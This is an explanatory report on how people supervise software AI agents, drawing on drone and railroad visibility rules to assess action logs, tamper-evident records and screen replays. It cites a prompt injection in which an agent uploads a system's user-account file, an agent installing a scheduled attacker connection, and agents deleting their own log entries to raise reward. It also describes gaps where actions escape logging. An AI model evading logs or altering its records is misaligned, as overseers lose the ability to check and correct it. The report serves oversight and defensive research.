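# Perceptual access as a requirement for supervising software agents

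## What line-of-sight rules ask, and how software agents act

Perceptual access is the ability of the person in charge of a machine to find out what it is doing, and to what, in time to intervene. Someone flying a small drone gets this access by watching the drone. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. The overseer, the person answerable for noticing and correcting what the agent does, cannot watch it directly and can look only at records and displays that someone has built.

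Regulators of drones and remotely controlled trains have had to specify what a supervisor needs to see, and under what conditions a camera or data feed may replace direct sight. Their rules do not cover software agents, but they are useful here because they break "being able to see it" into parts that one can check separately.

### Drones and the unaided eye

In the United States, Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations governs most commercial flights of small drones. Section 107.31, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires the crew to be able to see the drone throughout the entire flight, with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. It also gives the purpose of looking. The crew must be able to:

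1. know where the drone is;
2. determine its attitude (its tilt in the air), altitude and direction of flight;
3. observe the airspace for other traffic or hazards;
4. determine that the drone does not endanger anyone's life or property.

Only the first two items concern the aircraft itself. The others concern its surroundings, so a pilot who watches only the drone does not meet them.

The rule distinguishes being able to see the drone from actually watching it. The remote pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the flight, must be able to see it. So must the person at the controls, if that is someone else, and the visual observer, if the crew uses one. Either the observer, or the pilot and the person at the controls, must watch the drone. An observer must stay in effective communication with the other two at all times, and nobody may do any of these jobs for more than one drone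 at once.

A live video feed does not satisfy the rule, however good it is. While the FAA was drafting the text it adopted in 2016, news organizations, UPS and the drone maker DJI urged it to accept "first-person view", in which the pilot flies by a camera on the drone. DJI argued that existing technology already kept pilots oriented better than human observers did. The FAA replied in the rule's preamble, reprinted by the law firm Rupprecht Law, that a narrow lens, covering at most 30 degrees horizontally and 10 degrees vertically, cuts off the peripheral vision people use to notice approaching aircraft. A wide lens spreads the same pixels over more sky, so another aircraft must come closer before it fills enough of them for the pilot to detect it. The FAA added that the video travels by radio, which is subject to interference, and that a sharper picture needs more bandwidth and may suffer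 more interference.

The FAA also had no validated data on whether pilots could fly safely using video in place of direct sight, or on how good a camera would have to be. It left pilots free to use video for other purposes and allowed waivers case by case. Other proposed substitutes failed because each replaced only part of what a pilot's eyesight does. Geofencing keeps a drone inside a set boundary but does not reveal a passing helicopter. A collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft by their transponders cannot detect terrain or aircraft without transponders.

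Unaided sight can fail as a safeguard when pilots misjudge what it requires. The FAA's *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye*, an article on visual line of sight last updated in April 2026, counts at least 17 confirmed or probable collisions between drones and other aircraft since 2017. Inspectors found that none of the drone pilots had complied with the line-of-sight rule, including those who thought they had. Some had not been watching the airspace, and others had overestimated their ability to spot a low-flying aircraft. This finding is partly circular, since a pilot whose drone hits a helicopter has almost by definition failed to see it in time. The article's calculation of how far a pilot needs to see is more instructive. A US Navy study found that an undistracted pilot takes an average of 12.5 seconds to react to another aircraft. A helicopter at 115 miles per hour covers about 0.4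 miles in that time, which the FAA rounds up to half a mile, so the pilot needs a clear view at least that far in every direction.

### Trains and the equivalent camera

A railroad has a similar problem whenever a locomotive pushes cars from behind, because the engineer cannot see what lies ahead of the leading car. Section 218.99 of the rail safety rules requires "point protection" for these movements, which means that a qualified employee must visually determine that the track is clear and give the signals or instructions that control the movement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the track is clear if no other equipment or conflicting movement occupies it, the switches are in the right position, there is room for the cars, and the road and pedestrian crossings on the way are protected. Where a crossing has only flashing lights or signs, someone must clearly see that no traffic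 is approaching or waiting, and the train may not cross faster than 15 miles per hour.

The railroad rule, unlike the drone rule, allows cameras to replace direct sight if the technology and the procedures for using it together provide "an equivalent level of protection to that of a direct visual determination". The Federal Railroad Administration (2008) issued an appendix with the rule to explain this standard, and CustomsMobile's *Appendix D to Part 218* carries the text as it stood in August 2026. The railroad has to consider whether the viewer needs color, how wide the camera's angle is, how large the monitor is and where it is placed, and whether the system works at night or in bad weather. The monitor must show enough for the viewer to determine that the track is clear as the rule defines it. Most malfunctions should be detectable, and the railroad must stop relying on the cameras after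 a malfunction until it has fixed the fault.

Much of the appendix concerns people. Before the move, a briefing must settle who is watching, how far that person can see, at what speed their observation remains reliable, and how the engineer will be told. The agency was particularly worried about yardmasters, who run rail yards and have many other duties. A distracted yardmaster might give a crew the wrong answer about whether the route is set, and the crew might have no other way to discover the mistake in time.

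That worry connects with another part of section 218.99, which bars the employee directing the movement from "any task unrelated to the oversight" of it. Appendix D applies the same ban to an employee at a monitor. SMART Union's *FRA safety advisory on shoving movements*, a rail union's reprint of an agency notice, explains the ban's origin. The agency had first proposed that the employee keep the leading end continuously in sight. It adopted the ban on unrelated tasks instead, because the original proposal would have required more employees to walk beside the leading car or ride on it, where they could get hurt. According to the NTSB's *Shoving Movements*, a safety alert from the federal accident investigator, 14 of the 20 conductor deaths reported between January 2020 and July 2025 involved conductors riding trains during shoving movements.

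Instead of watching continuously, the directing employee can clear a stated distance and tell the engineer to proceed. The engineer must stop within half that distance unless the employee gives further instructions.

The conditions are stricter for remote control. A remote-control operator drives a locomotive by radio, often from the ground, and the rule treats this as a pushing movement unless the operator rides the front of the leading locomotive with a view ahead. At the start of a pushing movement, the operator or another crew member must see which way the equipment actually moves. If another crew member is watching and the operator receives no confirmation, the movement must stop immediately.

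Appendix D adds seven conditions for remote-control operators who rely on cameras at road or pedestrian crossings, on the grounds that the public does not know railroad procedures and trouble at a crossing can develop quickly.

- A team from the railroad, the Federal Railroad Administration, the state and local government must first evaluate the crossing, including its traffic, its sight distances and the number and angles of cameras it needs.
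- The crossing must have flashing lights, gates and, where appropriate, train detection that gives drivers a constant warning time.
- The operator must watch the monitor personally. For other pushing movements a colleague may do it.
- The cameras must show the rail approaches from each direction, so that the operator can judge how close the train is.
- They must also show the speed and behavior of approaching drivers.
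- The picture must be sharp enough to show whether the lights and gates work, or a separate system must alert the operator immediately when they do not.
- The railroad must notify the agency in writing once the system is in use.

The evaluation team may drop some of these where physical barriers stop motorists from driving around the gates.

The rule also covers cases in which nobody can see well enough. For crossings that have only lights or signs, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2025-02* (2025) restates that if fog, vegetation or a building prevents a complete visual assessment, the train may not cross until a qualified employee stands at the crossing to protect it. The advisory followed four deaths. In one of them, at Northlake, Illinois, in 2020, a remote-control operator with 21 years of service was riding the cars toward a crossing. About one and a half car lengths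 away, the operator saw an approaching truck, waved at it and applied the emergency brake, but the train could not stop in time.

### What Part 108 would put in place of sight

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would let drones routinely fly where no one can see them. These "beyond visual line of sight" flights would have their own rules, and operators would no longer need individual waivers. Part of the FAA's reasoning, according to a passage of the proposal that appears in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), is that drones carry no responsible person on board and the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention.

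The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists the proposed substitutes for visual line of sight. The agency would approve each operating area in advance, and operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage and have a procedure for lost contact. Companies under FAA supervision, called "automated data service providers", could supply the services that keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. DroneLife (2025) describes two of the concepts involved, strategic deconfliction, which compares planned flights before takeoff to prevent conflicts, and conformance monitoring, which raises an alert when a drone behaves abnormally. Drones would also detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. Operators would record every flight, including its path and altitudes, and report losses of control or communication.

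This scheme keeps people involved, but at a greater distance. A flight coordinator, who would not need a pilot's certificate, would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, and an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which reviewed the public comments, reports that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems rather than fly the aircraft directly. Industry groups and many operators objected that this removes human intervention as a safeguard.

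The dispute is over aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that drones would have to detect these aircraft only in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C) or over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would generally have to give way to the drone, unless it was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. That is a strange duty to place on a helicopter pilot, since the FAA concedes in its own article on line of sight that it is hard to spot a drone from a helicopter in time. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way, and in January 2026 the agency reopened the comment period on that subject and on the broadcasting equipment.

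*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, criticizes the reliance on population density. The number of people living below a drone affects how much harm it does if it falls, but has much less to do with its chance of meeting another aircraft. The analysis recommends independent detection for drones wherever they run a meaningful risk of encountering aircraft that do not broadcast their position, so that a failure in one layer of protection does not defeat the rest.

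None of this is in force. Ryan (2026) reported on December 3, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the final rule had been under federal review since July 10. The statutory deadline for issuing it is December 7.

### How a software agent works

At the center of an agent is a model, a program that takes in text and often images and produces text. A model cannot click a button or delete a file by itself. A second and quite ordinary program, the harness, does those things for it, and the two work in a cycle:

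1. The harness sends the model the user's task, with a list of the available tools and the format for requesting each one.
2. The model writes a reply. The reply may contain a tool call, which is a request to do one thing, such as open a page, edit a file, run a command or send an API request.
3. The harness carries out the call, unless its settings forbid the action or require a person's approval first.
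4. The harness returns the result to the model, as text or as a screenshot.
5. The model takes in the result along with the earlier steps and writes its next reply.

The cycle may repeat a few times or several hundred. It normally ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. This message is the agent's self-report, its account of what it did and what resulted. The model can observe the world only through the results of its tool calls, so it can be as badly informed as an operator relying on a poor camera.

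Suppose the owner of a small online shop discovers that its delivery company cut the price of parcels to Norway on December 1, and that the shop has kept charging customers the old price. The owner asks an agent to look up the new price on the delivery company's website, correct the shop's software and refund everyone who paid too much. The agent uses a browser, a code repository and an API to do this, and the owner, sitting at the desk, would see something different in each.

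The browser comes closest to a drone in the sky. If the harness displays the window, the owner can watch the agent log in, open the price list and scroll down the table. If the browser runs on a remote server with no display, the owner can't watch it unless someone has arranged to capture the session. Even with a perfect view of the window, the owner might see one row for parcels under two kilograms and another for heavier ones without knowing which price the agent took.

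A code repository stores a program's files and the history of changes to them. The agent searches the files, finds the price table, changes a number, runs the shop's automated tests and saves the new version. On screen, this appears as text scrolling past, probably too fast to read. Afterwards the owner can open a "diff", which shows exactly which lines the agent removed and added. This account of the edit is more exact than any view of a drone. But if the checkout page keeps its own copy of the delivery price in another file that the agent never touched, the diff won't include that file, and customers will keep paying the old price.

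For the refunds, the agent uses the payment company's API to list orders to Norway since December 1 and then request a refund for each. No window opens and no pointer moves. If the harness displays the exchange at all, the owner sees an order number, an amount and a short reply confirming success. Nobody at the desk sees the effects, meaning the changes that the agent causes in the world outside the model. Here, the effects are money leaving the shop's account and perhaps emails arriving in customers' inboxes.

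### Five questions for each channel

An overseer's view of such a run comes through channels: a log of the tool calls, a view or recording of the screen, the agent's own account. The transport rules suggest what to ask of each. (They regulate the watcher as well, with one drone per person and no unrelated tasks, but those are demands on people's attention, and no improvement in a channel can meet them.)

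**Is it independent of the agent?** A pilot who watches a drone directly does not rely on its cameras or radio, whereas one who watches through an onboard camera may lose the picture when it matters most if the radio fails. With a software agent, supervisors first need to establish who or what wrote the record. A log that the harness writes as it carries out each call is a different kind of evidence from a closing message composed by the model. It also matters whether the agent could have altered the record, for instance through command-line access to the folder where the harness stores it.

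**Is the view complete?** Section 107.31 covers the entire flight, and Appendix D calls for most camera faults to be detectable, so that crews can tell when part of the view is missing. The railroad rules also let crews rely on a signal called a "shove light" for certain tracks. It must stay lit for as long as the track is empty, so a crew has no reason to mistake a burnt-out bulb for permission to proceed. Gaps in software records are often harder to detect. If the agent in the shop writes a short script that sends sixty refunds, the harness may record only the call to run the script and none of the sixty requests inside it.

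**Does it show the surroundings?** Half of the drone pilot's list concerns things other than the drone, and the crossing cameras must show how motorists are driving. For an agent, the surroundings are the files it did not open, the customers it did not refund and the other people working on the same system. Suppose the payment company's API returns orders fifty at a time and the agent requests only the first fifty. Every refund on the record is correct, but the customers further down the list get nothing.

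**Can the overseer understand it?** Section 107.31 requires a drone pilot to be able to tell which way the aircraft is heading, so seeing it as a dot in the sky is not enough. The rail appendix likewise judges a monitor by whether the viewer can make a particular decision from it. A software agent's owner can easily read a record of a three-euro refund on a numbered order, but cannot judge whether the refund is right without also seeing the original charge and the new price.

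**Does it arrive in time to act?** The operator at Northlake had a clear view but too little track left to stop. How much time an overseer needs depends on what the agent is about to do. The shop's owner can easily restore the old price table a week later, but a refund to the wrong customer may be hard to recover, and nobody can unsend the email that announced it. A loaded train needs distance to stop, whereas a harness can hold a refund request until the owner has read it, if someone has set the harness to wait.

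## Action logs and what they leave out

An action log records an agent's tool calls and their results. The harness or another system writes it during the run, so it does not depend on the agent's own account. But it can record only what passes through the program that writes it, and an agent's actions can have many effects elsewhere.

### From tool call to log entry

Suppose the agent in the online shop refunds three euros on order 1048. As the harness carries out the tool call, it writes an entry, which might look like this:

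```
time        2026-12-04 10:02:14 UTC
run         norway-refunds
step        41
parent      step 38 (refund overcharged orders)
agent       shop-agent, version 2.4
acting for  shop owner
tool        refund_order
arguments   order 1048, 3.00 EUR
result      accepted, refund R-5531
```

The parent field ties the refund to the larger step it belongs to, which helps once a run has hundreds of entries. An overseer needs the arguments most. If the log omits them, the owner learns that the agent made a refund, but not to whom or for how much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two separate measures. "Action coverage rate" is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and "record fidelity" is the share of necessary fields that the record includes for each recorded action. A log that notes every database call but omits the queries scores well on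 coverage and badly on fidelity.

Current designs still make this mistake. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

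If the harness logs a call only after it succeeds, a call that crashes halfway may leave no trace even though it changed something. Sample code in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) avoids this by writing one entry before the call and another if the call fails. The first entry contains the time, the session, the function's name and the phase of the call. It omits the arguments, although the paper lists parameters among the things to log.

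*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a fuller scheme, a prototype that records each action under eight headings. It records what the model proposed separately from what ran, so a reader can spot any change between the two. The other headings cover the verdicts of automatic policy checks, human approval, effects, the sources the agent had consulted, software versions and any delegation from another agent. The prototype leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers and versions. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log reasoning too, including plans the agent rejected. This reasoning may be useful to a reviewer, but unlike the rest of the entry, it is written by the agent itself.

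### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardizes the operational data programs emit, is trying to keep each harness from inventing its own field names. Without shared names, an overseer with several agents could have to learn several kinds of log. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. A span can point to a parent span, so an agent's run becomes a tree, with the run at the top and the model calls and tool calls beneath it.

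OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and for the agent's identifier, name and version. For an agent span, only the type of operation and the model's provider are always required. The instructions given to the model and the text of its messages are "opt-in", so a system can follow the conventions without keeping any of that content. The conventions also include a field for a tool call's arguments. TinyFish, a software vendor, points out that a developer can use the identity fields to see which software ran, but an auditor can't use them to find out who authorized it to act.

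The conventions are in use but unfinished. According to documentation from Honeycomb, a monitoring company, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can already emit the conversation identifier, the model and the tool name in this format. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in each release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked "Development" on August 21, with no official release. Two logs that both follow OpenTelemetry may therefore use different field names and keep very different amounts of detail.

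### Four places to make a record

The harness is the natural place to start, because every tool call passes through it in order, along with the call's arguments and the model's reply. But it can't record what happens inside a tool. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape logging at this level. The harness records that it ran the command, but it can't log the programs that the command starts.

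Those programs must still send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. AgentSight records these requests using eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It also attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses, which lets it capture messages to and from the model in readable form. It then matches actions to messages by which process started which, by timing (within 100 to 500 milliseconds), and by shared text such as a filename.

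In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent the machine's file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from fetching the page to the upload, and condensed 521 events into 37. Across three programming tasks, it slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9%. But kernel events don't show what the data means, because the kernel handles the correct price for a parcel to Norway the same way as an incorrect one.

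A proxy or gateway between the agent and the services it uses can also keep a log. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a variant in which a separate component must sign every request that needs a credential. When it signs or refuses a request, it records the agent, the person the agent acts for, the action, the target and the outcome. Editing a local file needs no credential, so the component can log only what the agent's runtime reports about the edit, and it labels those entries as reported by the runtime.

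Finally, the service the agent acted on keeps its own records. The payment company's records are the closest to the effect and do not depend on the shop's harness, but they cover only that service, and the owner may not be able to get all of them. The service's current state is a poor substitute for its history because it omits whatever the agent later overwrote or undid. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) built tasks in which later requests often corrected earlier ones, and between 38% and 41% of the agents' actions left nothing in the final state. That share reflects how Theodoro designed the tasks, but corrections are an ordinary part of office work.

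The script from the previous section, which sends sixty refunds in one go, would leave a different record in each place.

| Place | What the record would hold | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The command that ran the script, and anything the script printed | The sixty requests, unless the script printed them |
| Operating system | The script's process, the files it opened, its connections to the payment company | Order numbers and amounts, unless the tracing also captures the traffic before encryption |
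| Network proxy | Sixty requests and replies, if the proxy can decrypt them | The reason for the refunds, and any refund sent by another route |
| Payment company | Sixty refunds and what became of each | Which program used the account, and why |

### Coverage, and three cases that reduce it

A simple ratio makes these differences comparable:

*coverage = actual effects that the log records ÷ all actual effects*

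The overseer has to decide which effects count. A log entry records an effect only if a reader could identify the effect from it. This standard is stricter than counting actions, because a single action can have thousands of effects.

Installing a software package is a common example. The command downloads other people's code, including the package's dependencies, and many installers let that code run its own setup scripts. Suppose one such command writes 1,200 files and opens 30 connections, or 1,230 effects in all. The harness logs the command but identifies none of its effects, so its coverage is zero. A kernel trace might record all 1,230. That would give the owner complete coverage, but the entry showing that a setup script had added a line to a startup file would be hard to find among more than a thousand harmless ones.

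Theodoro measured something similar by giving an agent a batch tool, which runs a script of many operations in a single call. Theodoro had predicted that the agent would send 5% to 30% of its actions through the tool, but it sent 85.6% of 1,283, so only about 14% were listed individually in the harness and gateway logs. A second model sent 97.0% through the tool. Those logs included the text of each script, so a patient reader could work out the individual operations, whereas the entry for a package install contains only the package's name.

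Logging a browser click loses information in a different way. Suppose the agent enters the new delivery price on the shop's administration page and clicks "Publish". The harness logs a click at certain coordinates, perhaps with a screenshot. The click makes the browser send one request that stores the price and another that tells the shop's server to email 200 customers about it. The logged click identifies at most one of these 201 effects. A network log holds both requests, but it records the emails only as a single instruction. The email provider's log covers 200 of the 201 effects, or 99.5%, but omits the price change, which is the only thing the owner asked for. Coverage counts every effect equally, so a high figure is reassuring only if the missing effects are minor.

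Whether an agent clicks or calls an API affects what an overseer can check. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a click carries little meaning by itself, even when it confirms something destructive. Shell commands and API calls are often easier to audit, but a single one can do much more damage than a click.

In the third case, the log records effects that never happened. Many services answer a request with "accepted", which means that they will process it later. Suppose the payment company accepts all 60 refunds, but four fail that night because the customers have closed their cards. The log then has 60 successful entries for 56 actual refunds. Its coverage is 56 out of 56, but four entries would mislead anyone who took "accepted" to mean "paid". Coverage should therefore be paired with a second measure, the share of recorded effects that occurred.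 Zhao notes that financial auditors have long distinguished "completeness", which means that every event is in the books, from "occurrence", which means that every event in the books happened. The owner could discover the four failures only by asking the payment company again the next day.

An agent's actions can also take effect long after it has stopped. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a scheduled job. An attacker gets an agent to install a task that runs every hour and opens a connection to the attacker's machine. By the time the task runs, the agent has exited, and the operating system's scheduler starts the program. The harness log records only the installation. Ordinary kernel tracing captures the connection but cannot link it to the request that caused it. AgentSight cannot make that link either, because the scheduler is not a descendant of the agent's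 process and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window.

AgentLoupe solves the problem by attaching a label to each file that the agent writes. Any program that later opens the file inherits the label, which identifies the exchange with the model that led to the file. The tool traced the scheduled job back to its origin and slowed the agent by no more than 8%. But Bao and colleagues tested it on only two constructed cases and have not measured how often labels go missing or spread to unrelated programs.

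### Whose action, and how much of it

An overseer who finds a harmful entry still has to establish which agent was responsible, and delegation makes this harder. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which picks a third-party tool. The tool then calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent making the call, but not that the first agent started the task or how the tool was chosen. The Singapore Consensus assigns this problem to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that divides work among agents, and asks them to keep the records coherent across organizations.

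When an agent shares an account with staff, the logs of the systems it uses may also fail to show who acted. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a company's mail gateway shows four outgoing emails from the account an agent uses, while the agent's log records three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, its log may have dropped an entry, or a staff member may have used the account. The surviving records don't show which happened. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each message, and giving every action an identifier that appears in both logs so that an auditor can match the entries.

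Logs can also have gaps because recording tools often cut off long outputs. AgentLoupe keeps at most about 128 kibibytes of each captured message and marks the record as truncated when it loses the rest. This mark serves the same purpose as the railroad rule's requirement that camera faults be detectable. Without the mark, an owner might mistake the first few hundred orders in a cut-off list for the complete list.

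An agent with command-line access could also change the log. Theodoro cites experiments by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and also without being asked when it increased their reward. The obvious remedy is to keep the log where the agent has no permission to write.

### What a hash chain can prove

Where that is not possible, or where an outsider has reason to distrust the company running the agent, cryptography can make later changes detectable. Nian and colleagues rank the options in four levels:

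- no protection;
- an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones;
- a hash-chained log;
- a signed log, which a third party can verify without relying on the system that produced it.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the amount in entry 41, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. They can correct entry 42, but then its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 43, and so on to the end of the log.

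A forger who controls the whole file can recompute everything after the change. To prevent this, the recorder can regularly deposit its latest fingerprint with someone else. Agent Flight Recorder combines the fingerprints of every hundred or so events into one 32-byte value and publishes it on a blockchain. Each event took about 48 microseconds to process and 512 bytes to store, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different people different versions of the log.

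These measures don't reveal an action that was never logged. If the harness performs 42 actions but doesn't log the 41st, the entry for the 42nd links to the entry for the 40th and the chain is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals.

Zhao gives a short proof that the limitation is unavoidable. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with the approval that company policy requires. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, as are their signatures and published fingerprints. Any procedure that reads only these records must therefore give the same answer in both cases, even though the agent followed the policy only in the first. The only sound answer is that the question is undecidable. A mail gateway that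 the agent's operator does not control would make it possible to tell the two histories apart, because its records would differ between them.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record of a coding tool called aider and then made the tool falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger kept outside the harness exposed every falsification.

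Some designs try to make missing records detectable. Agent Authenticator sends out a signed "heartbeat" at intervals, so that stopping the recorder leaves a provable gap. Similarly, a railroad crew cannot mistake a failed shove light for a clear track. The gap in the heartbeats shows that the recorder was off, but not what the agent did during that time. The receiving service can also number actions so that a missing number reveals a missing entry, though this works only for actions that reach the service's counter.

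Special hardware can help with a separate problem, checking whether the right software wrote the log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an ordinary agent record to an aircraft crew's logbook. It proposes pairing the agent record with evidence from a chip that the operator did not build, as aviation pairs the crew's logbook with a sealed flight recorder. The hardware can confirm which platform wrote the record, but the account of who authorized what still comes from the record itself.

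### How complete the records are

Dai and colleagues have made the most direct comparison so far between what harnesses record and what actually happened. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks, using models from three companies, and kept a separate ledger outside the harnesses. The ledger recorded each harness's exchanges with the model, and the programs it started and files it changed, because a harness cannot avoid going through these two points. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 (9%) would have misled a reader.

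Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent, a research tool that accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model to send only one, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or one other kind of rejection occurred in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so no effects are missing from the record, but a reviewer trying to learn what the agent attempted would see no sign of a gap.

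Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log.

The records were still useful for reconstructing what went wrong. Given the record of a run, three AI models named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of cases, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. They were much worse at telling whether a record had been altered. The researchers made one careful change to a copy of each of 115 records, and the model that did best at this task flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

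A mechanical comparison with the outside ledger, under rules fixed before the runs began, found 64 of 66 alterations (97%) and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Although no task lasted more than seven minutes, the gap between 49% and 97% is a strong reason to fund a second record before funding more careful readers of the first.

Records also disappear through ordinary breakdowns. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system with two logs, one written by the sender of each request and one by the receiver. Each log traveled through a relay, and in the main experiment Theodoro shut down both relays for 15 to 45 seconds during runs of about two minutes. The sender log lost 19% of actions and the receiver log lost 30%. 6.8% of actions appeared in neither log and left no trace in the final state. Without outages, neither log lost any actions. These percentages depend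 on how long the relays were down, so they are weak evidence of how much a working company loses.

Theodoro's main interest was in estimating the number of missing actions, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. It compares incomplete lists:

*missing actions ≈ (actions only in the final state × actions only in the logs) ÷ actions in both*

Suppose 150 actions appear in both the logs and the final state, 100 only in the logs, and 30 only in the final state. The final state shows 150 of the 250 logged actions, or 60%. If it also shows 60% of the actions missing from the logs, the 30 found only there are 60% of 50, so 20 actions appear in neither source. The formula gives the same answer, 30 × 100 ÷ 150 = 20.

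The method's range contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs. When Theodoro used only the two logs and ignored the final state, that figure fell to 10. The backup log added very little because it travelled by the same route as the original, so the same outage removed the same actions from both.

The method also assumes that the logs and the final state miss different things for unrelated reasons. In a simulation, Theodoro made log losses one-fifth more likely for actions that the final state could not show. The range then contained the true total in only 18.7% of trials, and nothing in the output showed that the assumption had failed. Anyone who relies on such an estimate therefore has to confirm the assumption from the system's design.

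## Live screen views, screenshots and replays

When an agent works through a graphical interface, the log entry for a click may contain only a pair of coordinates. A screenshot shows what was at that spot. Many agents already take screenshots because the model needs them to choose its next action, and developers can show the same images to an overseer.

### How an agent works from screenshots

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude's control of a desktop, describes how the usual cycle of tool calls works with screenshots. The model requests a screenshot, then specifies an action and a position in pixels, such as a left click 640 pixels from the left edge and 60 from the top, and the harness carries it out. The harness can reply to a click or keystroke with just "OK", and then the model can get the result of the action only from the next screenshot.

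The agent may take several actions before that screenshot. The model can request a click, some typing and a screenshot in one reply, and the harness carries them out in order. In the online shop, the agent could select the price field, type the new price and press "Publish" before the harness captures anything. If developers want a person to confirm important actions, Anthropic therefore advises them to put the check before each action. It also warns that Claude sometimes acts as if an action had worked without checking that it did.

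Screenshots are often coarser than the screen. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude Code shrinks a screenshot of a MacBook Pro's 3456×2234 display to roughly 1372×887, about a sixth of the pixels. A model with a zoom tool can request a sharper picture of one region while the page is still open, but a reviewer who opens the shrunken screenshot later can't recover the lost detail.

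Agents that work only in a browser may need few pictures or none. With the toolset in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can read a page as a text outline of its links, buttons and fields, then click an item by its reference number or set a field's value directly. The number of images also varies by model. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a test in which agents study an existing application and rebuild it, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-6 Astra received a median of 53 images per run, while GLM-5.3 received no screenshots and worked from structured descriptions.

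A live view streams the screen while the agent works, and a replay lets the overseer review a recording or a series of screenshots afterwards. Developers can build either from the model's own screenshots or from a separate recorder. A separate recorder is better for oversight because it keeps recording when the model isn't taking screenshots.

### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, combines most of the features an overseer might want (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The user first edits and accepts a written plan. During the run, one half of the window shows text updates and the other half shows the live browser. Each step's updates sit under a banner that folds up when the step is complete. The interface animates the agent's clicks and typing so the user can see what it is about to do. When the browser component finishes a request,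 it returns a list of the actions it took and a screenshot of the final page. One request can include several actions, so the screenshot may show only their combined result.

The user can take control immediately by pausing the run or clicking into the browser. The interface then reminds them to tell the agent about anything they change.

An "action guard" decides which actions wait for approval. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The user has to approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while those that never are, such as scrolling, go ahead. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether to ask. In the shop, that model would judge the click on "Publish" that emails 200 customers, and the owner would get a chance to stop it only if the model recognized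 the risk. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* explains that users can also require approval for every action.

Even with this interface, people don't have to watch constantly, because it lets them run several tasks at once and marks the ones that need their input. Mozannar and colleagues write that the main limit on working this way is people's ability to oversee all those agents. Several of these researchers have since used the prototype's traces in three user studies of how people check finished runs.

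### What commercial agents show

The main commercial products in late 2026 offer a narrower view, and several can work while nobody is looking.

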